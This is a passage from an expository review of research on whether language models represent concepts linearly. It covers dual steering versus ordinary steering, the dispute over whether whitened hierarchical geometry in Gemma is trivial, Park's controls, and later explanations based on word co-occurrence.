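- **Probability on the counterfactual pairs.** The total for words such as "maintain" and "maintains" should stay constant while probability moves from one to the other.
- **Divergence of the off-target distribution.** This is the off-target part of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, with each pair merged into one item. Lower is better.
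- **Change in ranking.** For each item, they multiply its initial probability by the change in 1/rank, then add up the results. An item with probability 0.5 that falls from first to second place contributes 0.25.

Dual steering did better than ordinary steering in all three main comparisons: English ⇒ French in Gemma, yellow ⇒ green for the shapes, and carrot ⇒ broccoli for the photographs. In one Gemma example, the text ended "what it costs US taxpayers to build and", and the aim was to change the next verb to the third person. Ordinary steering gave much of the probability to "to" along the way, whereas dual steering moved probability from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". With the caption "a photo of one cat" and the concept cat ⇒ dog, the top result under ordinary steering was temporarily a picture of both animals.

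Ordinary steering does about as well as dual steering when the total probability on the counterfactual pairs stays roughly constant. This can happen when the model already puts nearly all its probability on those words and the probe scores them above unrelated ones. It happened often when the probe was the difference between average λ vectors. Steering research already commonly uses differences of this kind, taken at hidden layers, so dual steering may improve on existing practice less than the main comparison suggests. Even when the two methods do about equally well, ordinary steering could reorder the off-target items considerably.

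The second measure favours dual steering because, according to the theorem, dual steering minimises that quantity under ideal conditions. The other two measures make the result more convincing. The authors also selected Gemma contexts whose three most probable next tokens all belonged to the concept's word lists and together had a probability of at least 0.7. This selection doesn't obviously favour either method, but the tests don't show what happens when a concept has little to do with the next word. The authors report the results mainly as graphs, and measure the next-token distribution rather than the quality of longer steered text.

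### The output layer

The experiments in all three papers, like the theorems, cover only the output layer. In practice, much steering alters vectors at intermediate layers, and further computation transforms them before they reach the output. Park and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that estimating the geometry by whitening works only for the final layer, and in 2026 they left intermediate layers to future research. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* examines intermediate layers for hierarchies.

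*FishBack* (2026) shows how the steering calculation changes at earlier layers. A small change δ at an earlier layer moves λ by about Jδ, where J is a matrix, so the effect on the output depends on JᵀΣJ instead of Σ. The formula reduces to Park's at the last layer, where J is the identity matrix. Because J generally differs from the identity at earlier layers, the direction that disturbs the output least can differ from the one Park's formula gives.

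## The dispute over whether the geometry is trivial, and Park's reply

The 2025 paper drew public criticism in 2024, soon after it won its workshop prize. The LessWrong post *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* (2024) reported that nonsense categories produce the same pictures as animal categories. Satvik Golechha, Lucius Bushnaq, Euan Ong, Neeraj Kayal and Nandi Schoots then developed this criticism in *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, published in the ICLR 2025 blog track. They argue that Park's right angles and polytopes would appear even if the model had learned nothing about the concepts.

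### Emotions, nonsense and random vectors

The critics ran Park's code on two new sets of words from ChatGPT. One set contained emotion words under six headings, such as joy ("mirth", "bliss") and sadness ("anguish", "melancholy"). The other had five nonsense categories of roughly 100 unrelated words each. One category began with "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly".

The plots looked much like Park's plots of animals. Joy words lay near zero on the sadness axis, although the critics expected opposites to have negative values. The nonsense categories showed the same right angles as mammals within animals and also formed simplices. The right angles and polytopes remained when the critics kept the animal words but replaced Gemma's trained vectors with random ones.

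These plots share a weakness with the originals, because the words shown were also used to estimate the axes. Park and colleagues used their full word lists to estimate the axes for the animal plots. With a hundred vectors in 2,048 dimensions, there is almost always a direction along which all of them have the same value, whatever the words mean. The nonsense plots therefore show that the animal plots are poor evidence, but they don't show what happens to words left out of the estimate.

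### Why whitening makes invented hierarchies work

The critics' main theoretical argument starts with a model that has six tokens, a to f, and six dimensions. Whitening can make the six token vectors perpendicular to one another and equal in length. The critics then invent a hierarchy in which tokens a, b and c are "bleggs" and the other three are "rubes". Among the bleggs, a is a "lant", b is a "nant" and c is a "blip".

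Let each letter stand for a whitened vector of length one, and represent each category by the average of its members:

blegg = (a + b + c)/3 and lant = a

Then blegg·lant = 1/3 and blegg·blegg = 3/9 = 1/3, so

blegg·(lant − blegg) = 0

This is the right angle that Park's theorem predicts for "animal" and "mammal minus animal". The blegg vector is also perpendicular to lant minus nant. Any other grouping of the six tokens would produce the same right angles, so they are not evidence of what the model has learned.

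The critics' version uses the sum a + b + c instead of the average, which makes the product −2. This error doesn't affect their argument, because Park's definition fixes the length of each category vector, and the average has that length.

Gemma-2B has about 256,000 tokens and only 2,048 dimensions, so whitening can't make all its token vectors perpendicular. The critics reply that random vectors in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. The cosine between a random vector of length one and the first coordinate axis is the vector's first coordinate. The squares of all 2,048 coordinates add up to one, so each square averages 1/2,048. A typical cosine therefore has a size of about 1/√2048, or 0.022, which puts the angle about 1.3 degrees from a right angle.

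Whitening guarantees a similar figure for any vocabulary. Across all pairs of whitened tokens, the root-mean-square dot product is exactly 1/√2048 of the average squared length, whether the vectors come from a trained model or a random number generator. Small cosines between most tokens are therefore to be expected. But whitening fixes only this average, not which tokens have larger dot products with one another. In a trained model, those could be the animal words.

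### Joy, sadness and Park's concession

Park replied to the first post on LessWrong on 13 October 2024, beginning with joy and sadness. The critics had plotted joy words against the vectors for sadness and for emotions in general, but had not estimated a vector for joy, so their plot gave no information about the angle between joy and sadness.

Park estimated vectors for sadness and joy from the critics' word lists. The cosine between the two was 0.2246, an angle of about 77 degrees. The cosine between sadness and sadness minus joy was 0.6818, an angle of about 47 degrees. The critics had claimed in the caption of their plot that this second angle was a right angle.

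A cosine of 0.22 is about ten times the typical size for random vectors. Its positive sign fits Park's theory, in which joy and sadness share an "emotion" component just as mammals and birds share an "animal" component. But Park gave no shuffled baseline for these two numbers, and any word on both lists would by itself raise the cosine, so the numbers are stronger evidence against the caption than for the theory.

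The critics also objected that you can't steer a model both ways if opposites don't point in opposite directions. In *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, they argued that individual joy words should have negative values on the sadness axis. Under Park's definitions, however, any word that isn't about sadness should score zero on the sadness vector, whether it is "bliss" or "table". To steer from sadness to joy, you can add the joy vector minus the sadness vector, which makes joy words more probable relative to sadness words.

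On the broader complaint, Park agreed that the original experiments "lacked sufficient baselines" and pointed to a revised preprint that added them. He defended the polytopes by arguing that the contribution was to give concept vectors a definite length, from which polytopes follow. The theory also predicts that the words in each category gather at one corner, though he acknowledged that in practice they are slightly dispersed. The critics are right about the shape, since three vectors almost always form a triangle. Only the gathering of words at the corners could count as evidence for the theory, and it needs to be tested on words that weren't used to estimate the vectors.

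### Random parents, shuffled vectors and split data

The revised paper repeats the main WordNet test under several conditions. In each case, Park and colleagues measure the cosine between a parent category's vector and the child's vector minus the parent's:

| Token vectors | Parent category | Full word lists | Separate 70 percent samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | True parent | Near 0 | Near 0 |
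| Trained | Random category | Far from 0 | Far from 0 |
| Shuffled | True parent | Near 0 | Clearly negative, around −0.2 |

Park's weakest argument is that the random-parent result rules out high dimension as the explanation. If the child vector c and the random parent p are unrelated and equally long, c·p is close to zero, so (c − p)·p is close to −p·p and the cosine is about −0.7. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* also says in a footnote that the contrast largely reflects the trivial fact that a random vector has a nonzero length.

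For the shuffled control, the researchers kept the word lists but reassigned the token vectors at random, so "dog" might receive the vector for "France". This is equivalent to making up a parent category such as {dog, sandwich, running, France, scientist, diamond} with {dog, sandwich, running} as its child. With full lists, the cosines were still close to zero.

An appendix to the revised paper explains this with a calculation much like the one for bleggs. It treats the shuffled vectors as perpendicular, each with squared length d. If the parent list contains n words, the parent's average vector has squared length d/n. Every child word is also on the parent list, so its inner product with the parent's average is d/n, and so is that of the child's average. Subtracting the parent's average from the child's therefore gives a vector whose inner product with the parent's average is zero. Including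 every child word in the parent list is enough to produce the right angle. The critics were correct about this, and Park's group accepted it.

In the split-data control, the researchers removed the full overlap by drawing a separate 70 percent sample of words for each category, so a word could be in the sample for "mammal" but not in the one for "animal". With shuffled vectors, a word missing from the parent's sample has an inner product of about zero with the parent's average. Only 70 percent of the child's words are in that sample, so the inner product of the two averages is only 70 percent of what a right angle requires. For simple averages, the expected cosine is about −0.24 if the child has half as many words as the parent, and −0.16 if it has a quarter as many. These values are close to the −0.2 that Park and colleagues describe as "highly nontrivial" in a high-dimensional space.

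With the trained vectors, the cosines stayed close to zero, so mammal words outside the "animal" sample must have about the same product with the animal vector as those inside it. This isn't true of random vectors or nonsense categories. Park therefore holds that the control separates semantic hierarchy from set inclusion, and this is a good answer to the claim that the result is trivial.

The control is less conclusive about hierarchy. If the "child" were a random half of the animal words, the test would probably still give a right angle, because those words also share the animal component. The control therefore shows that the parent category has a learned component that extends to unseen members, but not that the child is a meaningful category.

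Two other comparisons in the revised paper help fill that gap. When the researchers estimated category vectors from shuffled tokens, held-out words had projections near 0 instead of near 1. Shuffling also removed the similarity between sibling categories such as birds and mammals. Siblings are not subsets of each other, so set inclusion can't explain why their trained vectors are similar. The sibling result is therefore better evidence of learned structure than the right angles on the full lists.

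### The critics' later versions

After an email exchange with Park's group, the critics acknowledged that the new shuffling controls were much better, but they remained concerned about steering. They still repeat their original claim in later versions. In the abstract of *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, they call the results "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces", and on the ICLR poster they say that completely random concepts follow "the exact same geometry". They don't address the split-data control in either.

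The longer text instead proposes a stricter standard, that the products be clearly smaller than the 1/√d expected by chance. That standard makes sense for full word lists, where invented hierarchies also give values near zero, but not for the split data, where shuffled vectors give about −0.2 and a value near zero distinguishes the trained vectors from them.

The critics' objection therefore holds for the animal plots, the mere existence of simplices and the right angles on full lists, but not for the held-out words, the sibling similarities or the split-data test.

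### Where the learned structure comes from

Andres Nava and Matthieu Wyart offer a simpler explanation for the results that survive. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, they start by observing that words close together in WordNet tend to appear near each other in text. In their fitted model, each extra step between two words in WordNet's hierarchy multiplies the strength of the words' association by about 0.29.

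They built artificial word vectors from this rule alone, without a language model, and applied Park's test with 70 percent samples. The cosines were close to zero, as they were for Gemma's vectors, but not exactly zero, even though the artificial data contained no noise. Nava and Wyart conclude that the geometry "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it".

This weakens the right angles as evidence for Park's strict definition, but it doesn't make them trivial. The structure comes from regularities in language, so a random matrix wouldn't have it. The broad-to-narrow pattern that Nava and Wyart predict appears in Gemma with or without whitening, so whitening can't be its only source.

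Their evidence does not fully support their conclusion about function. The theory applies directly to word2vec-style vectors, and they say that extending it to the training of transformers, the networks behind current language models, remains a challenge. They also compare their cosines with those for shuffled parents, a contrast that the survey criticises as weak.

### Which angles, and for which models?

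Yao and colleagues raise a more general problem with using angles as evidence. They argue that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of claims, and that none of the usual versions specifies how to measure angles. Researchers make that choice themselves when they report a cosine. Yao and colleagues ask them to state which changes of coordinates leave the representation the same, and to rely only on quantities that those changes don't affect.

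Park's whitened cosines meet this requirement at the output layer. Applying an invertible matrix to all the token vectors also changes their covariance, so the whitened cosines stay the same. But Park's version of whitening isn't the only one that meets the requirement. A covariance that gave common words more weight than rare ones would produce different cosines that are also independent of the coordinates.

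*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* warns against extending such findings to other settings. It argues that a claim about linear representation is well defined only for a particular model, layer, feature definition and dataset. For example, "gender" in Park's first paper means pairs such as "king" and "queen", whereas Anthropic's study of Claude looked at gender bias in sentences about nurses. The survey counted 612 papers that had used the term "linear representation hypothesis" by December 2025, many of which assumed the hypothesis to justify a method. On this view, the split-data result supports a claim about WordNet categories in the output vectors of Gemma-2B and LLaMA-3 8B, and other uses of the hypothesis need their own tests.

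### How the 2026 paper revises the approach

By 2026, Park had turned from angles to changes in the model's output. Park and colleagues call linear methods "often brittle", citing studies by others which found that steering directions are often ineffective, can disturb unrelated concepts and are sensitive to the strength of the intervention.

They also criticise the 2024 and 2025 papers for evaluating steering by logit differences, which are the log-odds between two tokens. They write that "logit differences are not probabilities," since two tokens can keep the same odds relative to each other while both lose probability to other tokens.

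The size of a logit change can also be misleading, because its effect on probability depends on the starting probability. Adding 3 to an outcome's log-odds raises its probability from 50 percent to about 95 percent, but from 0.01 percent to only about 0.2 percent. Both points apply to the 2025 steering results. For example, the small average change in the odds between mammal and reptile words doesn't show how much probability moved to or from words outside those categories.

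The revision changes the standard for successful steering to cover the whole output distribution. The earlier theorems concern odds and still follow from their assumptions. Whitening doesn't alter the model's probabilities, so the objection that whitening creates the result doesn't apply to them.
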